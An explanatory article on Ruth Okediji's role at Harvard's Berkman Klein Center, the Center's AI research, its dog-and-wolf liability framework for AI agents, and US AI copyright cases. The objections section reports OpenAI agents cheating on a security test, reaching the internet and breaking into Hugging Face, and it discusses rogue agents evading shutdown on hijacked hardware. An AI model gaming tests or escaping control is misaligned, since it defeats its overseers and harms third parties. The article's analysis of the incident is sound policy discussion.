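# Ruth Okediji and AI at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

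## What Okediji's post at the Berkman Klein Center involves

Ruth L. Okediji is a professor at Harvard Law School who specialises in international intellectual property law, the treaties and national rules that give people and companies exclusive rights over writings, inventions and similar creations. Much of her work concerns how those rules affect poorer countries. Since July 2017 she has also been a faculty co-director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University. The co-directorship is a seat on the Center's governing board, which had fifteen members in 2024-25. A full-time executive director runs the Center from day to day. Alex Pascal has held that position since July 2025.

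The Center studies how digital technology affects society and whether and how the law should respond. The Berkman Klein Center (2017) dates its founding to 1997, when Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman made the first large gift. Michael R. Klein's name was added in 2016 after another large gift. The Center began inside Harvard Law School and later became a university-wide body, a change that it credited partly to the guidance of departing board members when it was still called the Berkman Center. Staff and fellows do research, teach, hold public events and write software. The Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* lists 46 staff and a total community of 367 people, including fellows, affiliates and student assistants. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work, started at the Center. *A Letter from Executive Director Alex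 Pascal* describes the Center's present purpose as understanding digital technology and steering it so that people keep control over their lives, are treated with dignity and form real ties with one another.

### Okediji's route to the post

Okediji's family moved from Nigeria to New York when she was seven. *Harvard Portrait*, a short profile by Bolotnikova from December 2018, traces Okediji's interest in intellectual property to the books she read at the New York Public Library, where she went to escape the hostility she felt at school. She returned to Nigeria for her first law degree, at the University of Jos, and then took a master's and a doctorate in law at Harvard, finishing in 1996. She taught at the University of Oklahoma and, from 2003, at the University of Minnesota.

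Her scholarship and advisory work both dealt with how countries apply the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. The agreement obliges member states to protect copyrights and patents to a minimum standard but leaves them some choice in how they do it. Okediji advised governments and regional organisations on those choices, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ruth L. Okediji*, her work influenced policy in sub-Saharan Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. She also sat on a US National Academies committee on copyright and digital innovation in 2011-12 and a United Nations panel on access to medicines in 2015-16.

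Her best-known practical role came in 2013, at the conference that concluded the Marrakesh Treaty, which concerns people who cannot read ordinary print because they are blind or have another disability. Making a braille or audio edition of a book means copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Before the treaty, an organisation that had lawfully made such an edition in one country often could not send it to another, so a second organisation had to produce the same book again. The treaty requires member states to permit these editions without the owner's consent and to let them cross borders. It set minimum rights for users, whereas earlier copyright treaties had mostly set them for owners.

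Okediji was the chief technical expert and lead negotiator for Nigeria's delegation. She also gave technical help to the 54 states of the Africa Group, which bargains jointly in such talks. She later co-wrote a guide to the treaty for the World Blind Union, published in 2017. This work is relevant to the later disputes over AI because both concern when someone may copy a protected work without permission.

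On 30 March 2017 the Berkman Klein Center announced three new directors: Okediji, the computer scientist Margo Seltzer, and Rebecca Tushnet, a scholar of copyright and free speech. Harvard Law School announced Okediji's tenured professorship and her seat on the Center's board together in *Leading IP scholar Ruth Okediji joins Harvard Law faculty*. Jonathan Zittrain, the board's chair, said that the three would widen the Center's expertise and "lead to productive debates". Urs Gasser, then executive director, gave the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, a more specific reason. He expected Okediji's focus on the Global South to strengthen the Center's international research and its network of partners, Halper reported in *Ruth Okediji to Join Law School Faculty, Berkman Klein Center*. Okediji told Halper that she hoped to promote rules that expand access to information in developing countries,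 especially where internet access was under threat or underused. Neither the Center's leaders nor Okediji mentioned AI, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until more than five years later.

Harvard uses two titles for the post. The Law School's profile, *Ruth Okediji*, lists her as "Faculty Co-Director", while the Berkman Klein Center's profile lists her as "Director". The difference doesn't matter, since the Center's online directory, *People*, lists Yochai Benkler and Jeffrey Schnapp as faculty co-directors and William Fisher as a director, and all three sit on the same board as Okediji. She appears to still hold the post. The Harvard Arts & Humanities Division's *Ruth L. Okediji* listed her as Faculty Co-Director in August 2026, and the Center's directory included her on 2 December 2026. The August page is stronger evidence because the directory entry shows no title and the directory keeps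 some former staff.

### How the Center is governed

The faculty board formally has wide powers. When Martha Minow, a former dean of the Law School, joined it in December 2018, the Berkman Klein Center (2018) stated that the board shapes the Center's overall direction and determines "financial, research, academic, personnel, governance, and other key organizational decisions". The Berkman Klein Center (2020) repeated this description almost word for word when the computer scientist James Mickens joined. The executive director's job is to carry out the board's decisions. The Center set out this division of roles years earlier, when the board had thirteen members, and has not publicly replaced it.

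Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science who co-founded the Center, chaired the board in 2024-25. Okediji was one of fourteen other members. Some no longer worked mainly at Harvard; Gasser had moved to the Technical University of Munich and Seltzer to the University of British Columbia. Zittrain's position differs from that of the other directors, since the Center also calls him its "Faculty Director", in the singular, and he signed the opening letter of the 2024-25 update. In *Managing Director*, a job advertisement, Harvard University likewise describes the managing director as working with the executive director and "Faculty Director" to put the Center's priorities into practice, and does not mention the co-directors.

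The full-time leadership has changed several times during Okediji's tenure. Sue Hendrickson, who had followed Gasser as executive director, moved to a fellowship in 2023, as the Center announced in *Berkman Klein's Sue Hendrickson Becomes First Global Technology Governance Fellow* (2023). Elisabeth Sylvan, the managing director, took over in the interim. In June 2025 the Center named Pascal as the permanent replacement. He came from the Harvard Kennedy School, where he was a senior fellow working on AI policy. As a White House adviser from 2021 to 2023, he had helped lead US government initiatives on AI and social media.

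A year later the Center appointed Katy Doyle, who had spent twelve years at Harvard's Center for International Development, as managing director. According to the Center's *Meet BKC's New Managing Director*, Doyle is the chief operating officer and oversees programmes, operations and administration. The job advertisement describes the managing director as the executive director's deputy, who manages the administrative, technology and programme staff, oversees budget planning and helps to raise money.

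The Center announces such appointments in its own name, usually with a comment from the chair or the executive director. Zittrain welcomed Pascal in 2025, and Pascal welcomed Doyle in 2026. Okediji did not comment in either announcement. She may well have helped choose Pascal, since the board's stated powers include personnel decisions at that level, but the Center has not described how the board made the choice.

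No published document sets out what a single co-director may decide alone. The closest thing to a description of the work is the Center's thanks to John Deighton, a business professor who left the board in 2020 after twelve years. Deighton advised on the research agenda, fundraising, senior personnel, communications, annual budgets and long-term finances, and helped review fellowship applications. He also suggested speakers and introduced people at the Center to colleagues at Harvard Business School. Nearly all of this work was advisory, and other directors may do more or less.

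Directors are more visibly involved in the projects they run. Mickens, for example, became faculty director of the Center's two programmes on social media. The clearest example for Okediji is Global Access in Action, a Center project that tries to widen access to life-saving medicines through research and advice to drug companies. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ruth Okediji joins Global Access in Action as Co-Director* reports that she joined the existing project as co-director alongside Fisher, who also teaches intellectual property law. The project fits her earlier work on patents and access to medicines, and has no particular connection with AI.

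Besides her work at the Center, Okediji directs the Law School's Program on Biblical Law and Christian Legal Studies, co-directs Harvard's Christianity & The Common Good Initiative, and teaches courses on contracts, copyright, intellectual property and AI, according to *Ruth Okediji*, a conference biography from the ASU+GSV Summit.

### Terms from AI and copyright law

A **large language model** is an AI system that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to produce text. Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's numbers, often many billions of them, to make the correct token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and style as this process is repeated over an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, the trained model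 produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

**Training data** is the material from which a model learns. Language models learn from web pages, books, articles and computer code, while other models may learn from images or recordings. Gaps in the data also affect performance, and a model usually does worse in a language that has little digital text. Developers have to copy the material to use it, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from it nearly word for word. A court may judge these two acts of copying differently.

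**Copyright** gives the author of an original work control over copying, adapting and distributing it for a limited time, which in many countries is the author's life plus seventy years. It automatically protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone can use the underlying facts and ideas. US federal law also requires that the work exist in some lasting form, such as writing or a recording, so it doesn't protect a story passed on only by word of mouth. Okediji has long objected to this aspect of copyright. She told Bolotnikova in 2018 that copyright is "intimately bound up in the invention of the printing press" and often fails to capture the art and poetry of indigenous groups.

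**Fair use** is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new; the nature of the original work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the market for it. A reviewer who quotes a few lines of a novel has a strong case, while someone who posts the whole novel online has a very weak one. Most cases that reach court fall between these extremes, and no single factor is decisive, so a company often cannot be sure its copying is lawful until a judge rules. Many other countries instead list the specific kinds of copying they permit.

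**Text and data mining** means analysing large collections of works by computer to find patterns. A medical researcher might search a hundred thousand articles for signs that a drug causes a particular side effect. Copyright does not protect the facts the researcher wants, but the computer usually has to copy the articles before analysing them. The European Union and Japan have legal exceptions for such copying, while in the United States the researcher would rely on fair use. Training a language model also involves copying huge collections and extracting patterns, so AI developers often defend it as a form of mining. Many authors and publishers reply that a language model, unlike the researcher's finding about a drug, can write articles that compete with theirs.

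## The Center's work on AI from 2017 to 2026

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The Center's first large AI programme, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, began in 2017, the same year Okediji became co-director. The Center ran it jointly with the MIT Media Lab until 2022, and the initiative both conducted research and funded other organisations. Four donors gave a total of $26 million. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. The Center and the Media Lab had sent the funders their proposal by 1 June 2017, a month before Okediji took up her post.

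Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the Initiative for the consultancy Caribou Digital in 2022 and described how it chose its projects. A steering committee of eighteen people, six of whom could vote, hired Tim Hwang as director. Hwang coordinated the selection with the Center and the Media Lab and oversaw all the grants. The organisers wanted quick decisions and kept the process fairly informal. About $23 million went to 39 grantees for 42 projects. The Center and the Media Lab received $14.5 million of this, more than 60%. Another $8.1 million went to organisations that Hwang or the two institutions found through their networks, and an open competition on AI and the news distributed $750,000 in seven small awards.

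The projects varied widely. Yochai Benkler, one of the Center's other co-directors, wrote *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book about disinformation in American political media, with Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. The Media Lab ran the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Outside grantees included the Markup, then a new investigative news outlet, and the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigned against face surveillance. In 2017 the Center and a Brazilian institute, ITS Rio, held a three-day symposium on AI and inclusion for more than 170 people from over 40 countries. Inclusion was close to Okediji's interest in poorer countries, but the evaluators do not mention her in their account of the symposium or of how the Initiative was run.

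The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, commissioned the evaluation in August 2021. Caribou Digital's team reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and held 30 interviews. The Initiative had no explicit theory of how its grants would change policy or industry, so the evaluators reconstructed one and judged the results against it.

The evaluators counted more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, 33% had at least 100 citations and 31% had five or fewer. One grantee in four linked specific changes in policy or practice to its work, including a ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts and checks for bias at Amazon and HSBC. All the public-sector changes were local and in the United States. Most of this evidence came from the grantees, who had an interest in showing results, and a campaign is rarely the only cause of a new law. The evaluators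 also found it hard to tell whether people still used some of the software grantees had built.

Etulain and colleagues' main criticism was about who received the money. They concluded that the Initiative could have done more about diversity, given its international ambitions. Academic institutions got 80% of the money, and only six grantees were based outside the United States: two each in South America, the United Kingdom and Asia, and none in Africa.

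### A comparison of AI principles

While the Initiative was running, governments, companies and advocacy groups were publishing lists of principles for the responsible use of AI. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 of these documents to see how far they agreed. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at the Center's Cyberlaw Clinic, led the team, which grouped related principles from the documents into eight themes. A document counted towards a theme if it contained at least one principle in it.

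All 36 documents included fairness and non-discrimination. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97% of them, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Safety and security appeared in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appeared in 69%.

The agreement is partly a matter of wording. Two organisations can both endorse fairness and disagree about whether a particular lending system is fair. The study did not test whether any organisation kept to its principles. It also used a deliberate selection of 36 documents, so its percentages can't be extended to AI principles in general. Okediji was not one of the study's five authors.

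### The Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and the Law

In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center announced an Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and the Law to examine the legal questions AI was raising. The initiative opened on 17 October with a series of short talks by experts. *Ethics and Governance of AI*, the Center's online list of its work in the field, mentions the initiative only in connection with that event. The Center has since held many talks on AI and law, including one in May 2025 on legal frameworks for AI agents, but the list doesn't link them to the initiative. The list is only a selection, so the initiative may have produced more.

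The notice for the opening talks does not name the speakers, so Okediji may or may not have been one of them. Her name appears in only one entry in the Berkman Klein Center's list since March 2023, for a conversation about copyright and text mining that April. The entries are a sentence or two long and often omit the participants.

### AI scientists and a dashboard for chatbots

The Center began to do more technical work of its own in 2025. On 31 July it announced that it had appointed Joshua Joseph as its first chief AI scientist. Joseph is also a lecturer at Harvard Law School and a visiting scientist at MIT. His job at the Center involves identifying new questions about what AI can do and how to govern it, then developing and testing ways to address them, according to his interview with Farrar (2026), *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*.

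In December 2025 the Center published *Inside the Black Box*, which introduced a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about the person using it. Researchers at the Center built it with Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab. The work began before Joseph arrived, and the Center had hosted a talk about such a dashboard in March 2025.

The dashboard depends on a method from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, which can contain information the user never stated. To find it, researchers collect many conversations in which they know, for example, the user's level of education. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict that level from the numbers alone. If the probe also predicts well on conversations it was not trained on, the numbers must contain some information about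 education.

The same Harvard lab had described an earlier dashboard in 2024. It displayed a chatbot's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, and users could change them. If someone mentions working night shifts and taking the bus, the estimate of socioeconomic status may drop, and the chatbot may then suggest cheaper holidays. The user can raise the estimate and ask again to see whether it was affecting the answer.

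This second step matters because a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe can also be wrong about a particular person. Neither the Center's summary of *Inside the Black Box* nor its notice of the March talk mentions Okediji.

### The framework for AI agents

Joseph's other main subject has been AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. On 20 November 2026 the Center released a framework for identifying such agents and deciding who is responsible when they cause harm. It borrows from the way medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves.

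The idea came from Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser to the Center who teaches at Harvard Law School. About eight years earlier, Weinstock had led a reading group on self-driving cars and used dogs to explain how the law might deal with harm caused by something that isn't human. Weinstock told Roden (2026), in *A canine law provides a framework for leashing AI*, that a person bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a person bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. Weinstock later developed the comparison with Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Center's faculty director, partly through a course they taught.

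Staff at the Center worked on the same problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a closed workshop in February 2026 organised by Zittrain, Joseph and Alex Pascal, the executive director. Staff members Seán Boddy, Lucas Ferrer, Brigitte Fink and Nathan Darmon did the research and design. The participants discussed whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or the sort of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. A two-day workshop followed in March. Boddy is the first author of the resulting paper, *Charter of the AI Forest*, which the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* will publish. The published accounts of the workshops and the framework do not mention Okediji.

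The paper concerns tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation. A claim needs a defendant who answers to a court, normally a person or a company. Someone injured by an AI agent may be unable to find its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. The agent may also have no principal at all, which the paper presents as more worrying, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026).

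The framework sorts agents into four categories by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far they respond to an accountable owner. Farrar (2026) gives examples of these categories in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| Category | Danger | Accountable owner | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot for business owners | The city or company behind it |
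| Pit bull | High | Yes | Software that helps prioritise emergency patients | The hospital or manufacturer, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Often nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Possibly nobody under existing law |

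New York's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally fire workers for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody had programmed it to give that answer, but under the framework the organisations behind it would still have to correct the mistake and compensate anyone it harmed.

For agents with owners, the authors propose a "digital collar", a standard record of what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Websites could check the record before letting an agent in. An agent with no identifiable principal could instead incorporate, which would give it its own legal identity, like a company's. To use the open network, it would also need assets or insurance to pay for any harm. The authors think some ownerless agents might choose to incorporate because they would otherwise have little access to the network.

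One of Weinstock's examples was a bank that turns away agents without collars. Suppose a shopkeeper sends an agent to such a bank's website to pay a supplier $20,000. The collar identifies the shopkeeper and shows that the agent may make payments, so the bank admits the agent. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account, a court knows whose agent it was and can decide whether the shopkeeper, the developer or the bank should bear the loss.

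If the agent keeps running after the shopkeeper has died and the shop has closed, it no longer has a responsible owner, so the bank refuses it. If the agent incorporated and obtained insurance, it could be admitted again, and the victim of a mistaken payment could claim against the policy. But if the policy covered only $10,000, the victim would still lose half the money. The required level of insurance would therefore limit how well the scheme protected people.

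#### Objections to the framework

Some critics doubt that many agents are ownerless. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weinstock's group treats this incident as an early version of the wolf problem. The statistician Fung (2026), in *AI dog collars*, replied that developers wrote these systems and could restrain them if they chose. Fung added that computer systems keep extensive logs, so the company that runs an agent can usually work out what happened even if an outsider can't. This seems right about the Hugging Face case, where the developer was known. In the framework's terms, the case looks more like a pit bull that got loose. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is not a reply to the Harvard paper, similarly rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy frees people from responsibility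 for what it does. It argues that tort law can already divide liability among several parties.

The objection is weaker for an agent that has outlived its owner or that runs on hijacked computers. Joseph told Farrar that shutting down a rogue agent would require tracing the harm to it, finding its hardware and having the power to turn that hardware off. Each step could fail if the agent ran in another country or on anonymous servers paid for with cryptocurrency. The same difficulties would limit the collar, since an agent that nobody can locate could also carry a false one.

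Even an accurate collar would have to identify a particular agent. A dog has one body to tag, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running copies of different models. Joseph acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with dogs. People usually imagine an animal attack as a single violent act, whereas many low-risk agents might do serious harm only in combination. A system that judged each agent separately could classify them all as low-risk and miss the combined danger.

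Fung also asked what use a collar would be if the damage had already happened. A bank or shop would check the collar beforehand, which partly answers the question. For harm that still occurs, the collar's value depends on whether courts hold owners liable, and Fung doubted that American regulators wanted to make AI companies pay.

It may also be hard to know in advance which agents are dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable for the harm it does, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But an agent may behave well for months before doing harm, and its user would have had no reason to treat it as dangerous.

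The proposal to incorporate ownerless agents is probably the most contentious part. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has asked how anyone could punish an entity that has no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). Requiring agents to hold assets or insurance would address the lack of money. Some American states, however, have considered bills to bar AI from legal personhood, which could block the plan if passed.

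*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a stricter system, in which an agent without a clear owner could not register. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority and be refused wherever the rules applied, though the paper leaves open whether the law should one day recognise such agents as persons. This system avoids having to decide what rights an incorporated agent should have. The Harvard proposal, however, would give ownerless agents some reason to identify themselves, provided they respond to incentives as its authors expect.

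### Youth safety and the speaker series

In July 2026 the Center started a research initiative on AI and youth safety, to study how AI affects young people. It had already held events on related dangers, including one in October 2025 on the psychology of chatbots and who is liable for what they do.

The Center's speakers in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about how unusual a technology AI is. In April 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presented the paper "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools. The paper rejects both utopian and catastrophic predictions. A month later another talk treated artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, as a plausible prospect that national security officials should prepare for.

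Other speakers were more concerned with power and work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli talked about the hidden workers behind AI, and Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, discussed the concentration of power. Lawyers and policy experts from Anthropic, Discord, Meta and OpenAI took part in a panel in October 2026. Harvard Law School's *Research Programs* also reports a panel that autumn on chatbots that imitate the dead. The talk closest to Okediji's field was an April 2025 talk about intellectual property and a global "AI commons". The Center's short notice of it names no speaker.

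In February 2026 the law professor Gabriel Weil discussed how tort law could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A company that expects to pay for the harm its systems cause has a reason to make them safer. But no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and the courts might not survive one either. In earlier work, Weil therefore proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk in advance.

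The Center's leaders also differ in emphasis. Pascal argued in August 2026 that governments should regulate AI like any other technology and should not passively accept it as inevitable (Farrar, 2026, in *Harvard Expert*). Two months later, Joseph said that AI agents might not remain under collective human control and found it useful to think of the independent ones as "something like a new species".

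## Okediji in the debate over AI and copyright

### The 2023 conversation on text mining

On 18 April 2023, Okediji joined an hour-long online conversation about text and data mining and AI training. The Center organised it with the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative, whose director, Florian Martin-Bariteau, moderated. The other speakers were Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at Ottawa, and Faith Majekolagbe, a law professor at the University of Alberta and a fellow of the Center.

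According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Copyright, Text Mining and AI Training*, the organisers asked whether copyright law does and should support using protected works for these purposes without a licence, and whose interests were at stake. They were particularly interested in Canada and African countries. They planned to record the conversation, but their notices of it include no recording or transcript, so it is unclear what Okediji argued.

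The question matters in Nigeria, where Okediji earned her first law degree. Nigerian law allows "fair dealing", a doctrine related to fair use, and some brief or incidental copying for technical purposes. In *Copyright in the age of artificial intelligence*, Odeh (2024) argued that these rules are too narrow for training AI and could hold back Nigerian developers. He proposed an exception for text and data mining. Such an exception would have to satisfy the three-step test in TRIPS, a trade agreement on which Okediji has advised governments. The test limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

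A copyright exception would help a start-up in Lagos that wanted to train a model on Nigerian novels, but the novelists would lose the chance to charge for a licence. A strict law might not protect them either, because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. An American company could copy the same novels in the United States and rely on fair use, so strict Nigerian rules might mainly restrain Nigerian developers.

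Geist has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we need more Canada in the training data". In *We need more Canada in the Training Data*, Stephens agreed with the goal but argued that AI companies should buy licences for the material. The two disagree about whether creators should be paid when models are trained on their work.

### Two debates as moderator

Okediji has also moderated two public debates on AI and intellectual property, one of which, on 1 October 2021, was about patents. US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and courts have applied this rule more strictly to software since a Supreme Court decision in 2014. A company may therefore be unable to patent a new AI method if a court regards it as mathematics or steps a person could perform mentally. Supporters of reform say this uncertainty discourages investment. Opponents fear that broader patents would let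 patent owners block or sue companies that use basic techniques.

Okediji moderated a panel with Andrei Iancu, a former director of the US patent office; Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the appeals court that hears patent cases; and David Jones of the High Tech Inventors Alliance. The session's title, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Protecting and Promoting AI Innovation* (2021), called patent eligibility reform "an imperative" for national security and innovation. Three organisations co-sponsored the event with the Center, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body. Neither the title nor Okediji's role as moderator shows whether she favoured reform.

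The other debate was the Law School's Rappaport Forum on 30 October 2023, between Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley, a pioneer of digital copyright law, and Justin Hughes of Loyola Law School, who had advised the Obama administration on intellectual property. Okediji opened it by asking, "What is new about AI with respect to copyright?" She also asked why AI was not just another wave of change like the internet. Later she asked whether copyright owners should be able to sue over the copying involved in building AI models. Harvard Law Today reported the panellists' answers but none from Okediji.

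#### Samuelson's argument

Samuelson thought AI was only partly new. Player pianos, photocopiers and home video recorders had also alarmed copyright owners. But those machines made exact copies, while generative AI makes something new out of many earlier works. An image generator that has learned from pictures of many cats can draw a generic cat.

Samuelson said that courts had generally accepted copying done to extract information, especially when it enabled further uses that benefit the public. Courts also ask whether the new use has the same purpose as the original. An author writes a book to sell it, while a programmer might copy it to find statistical patterns for a productivity tool.

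This argument works best for models that never reproduce their training data. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers have since extracted exact or nearly exact text of some copyrighted works from some language models. The comparison of purposes also depends on how broadly a judge describes them. Finding patterns in novels is different from entertaining readers, but a company that finds those patterns to sell a novel-writing program has a purpose much closer to the novelist's.

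Samuelson added that ChatGPT had about 180 million users. She said that if the AI companies were infringing, all those users might be too, and courts might not like that result. She thought similar concerns had helped Sony win at the Supreme Court in 1984 against entertainment companies that had sued over its Betamax video recorder. Hughes replied that courts had shut down Napster, a music-sharing service that also had millions of users.

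Hughes had the stronger argument in this exchange. Popularity is not one of the four fair-use factors, and a company can be liable for the copies it made during training even if its customers have done nothing wrong. The two older cases also involved different kinds of copying, since Betamax owners mostly recorded broadcasts to watch later, while Napster's users obtained songs they might otherwise have bought.

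#### Hughes's argument

Hughes argued that building a language model involves copying that violates Section 106 of the US copyright statute, which lists owners' exclusive rights. Developers had trained many models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Developers of image generators also had to make more copies so that people could label the pictures. Hughes suspected that all the major companies kept their training sets.

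Few people dispute that developers copy works, but proof of copying doesn't establish infringement, because fair use is an exception to the rights in Section 106. Hughes needed to show that the exception did not apply, and his reply to Okediji's question about liability came closer to doing so. Many scholars call training a "non-expressive" use because the computer extracts patterns and nobody reads the work for its story or style. Hughes disliked people saying that a model "learns" or "remembers". If it does learn, he said, the process may be "quasi-expressive".

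Hughes's point weakens the label "non-expressive" without showing that training is unfair. A plagiarism checker copies essays only to compare them, whereas a language model writes fluently because it has learned how authors choose and arrange words, and copyright protects that expression in each work. However, copyright doesn't protect a general style, which may be all that a model retains from most books.

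Hughes had a stronger argument about piracy, which Samuelson expected to be one of the harder issues for the courts. Hughes also criticised Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, for calling innovation the "north star" of AI policy. Hughes thought a senator's goal should be the welfare of the American people.

### Okediji on the EU AI Act

Okediji contrasted innovation with welfare in July 2024, when she commented to Bloomberg Law on the European Union's AI Act. She said that the EU regulates markets explicitly for human welfare, while in American innovation culture "we innovate first and then we figure out the consequences". The Berkman Klein Center quoted the comment and summarized it to mean that the Act codifies a difference in values. Okediji was giving her own view here, unlike in her questions at the Rappaport Forum.

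The article covered a narrower issue, the Act's rules on disclosing training data. EU law already allowed companies to mine protected works for commercial purposes unless the owner opted out. But owners who opted out couldn't easily tell whether AI developers respected that choice. The Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to adopt a policy for complying with copyright, including opt-outs. Both duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Shoosmiths' *AI's copyright tango*.

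If a newspaper has opted out and then finds its website in a developer's summary, it has a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and possibly to sue. A novelist may learn less, because a summary need not name every book.

A summary could also help people sue in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *European AI Act Training Disclosures Expose US Copyright Risks* (2024) reported researchers' concern that American companies could expose themselves to copyright claims by complying with the Act. Mauricio Uribe, a partner at the law firm Knobbe Martens, thought disclosure would probably affect only disputes that had not yet reached court. Someone who has already sued can usually demand information from the company about its training data.

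It is less clear how far the Act applies to training outside Europe. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) points out that copyright law usually applies where the copying occurs, whereas the Act covers any model available to users in the EU and tries to reach training done elsewhere. A company might train a model lawfully in the United States under fair use and still face questions about whether it respected European opt-outs.

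Okediji's contrast fits the timing of the two systems, since the EU set conditions in advance while American developers copied first and waited for judges to rule. It fits the copyright rules less well. European law permits commercial developers to mine works more explicitly than American law does, and the disclosure duty is meant to help copyright owners exercise their rights, according to IAPP's *The EU AI copyright playbook*. That is a much narrower aim than human welfare. Other parts of the Act, such as its ban on some kinds of social scoring, support her contrast better.

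The comment is the most recent public remark in the Center's profile of Okediji. The profile includes nothing from 2025 or 2026, when American courts issued their first important rulings on AI training, but it is not a complete list of her statements.

### Where the American cases stand

By Lemley and Cooper's count, copyright owners had more than a hundred lawsuits pending against generative AI companies by November 2026. Only a few courts had decided whether training was fair use, and they disagreed.

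In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in northern California ruled in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that he found training on copyrighted books to be fair use, but not building a library of pirated ones. Facing possible liability for the library, Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning about training.

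That month, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors. But he thought training a language model on protected books without permission would usually be unlawful, because the model could flood the market with competing works. The authors lost because they had not produced enough evidence of this harm, a failure that Contreras (2026) attributes to poor lawyering. At the end of July 2026, the case was still heading for a trial on other issues, and the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft was also pending.

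On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training when it decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS used headnotes to train a search engine that found relevant opinions in response to questions. In February 2025, a trial judge had ruled that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported.

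The appeals court agreed that the use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some merit, since a headnote has to state a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two. If the court had found the headnotes unprotected under this doctrine, it would not have needed to consider fair use.

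In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the ruling to matter well beyond legal research. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so judges in New York and California, where many of the largest generative AI cases are pending, can decline to follow it.

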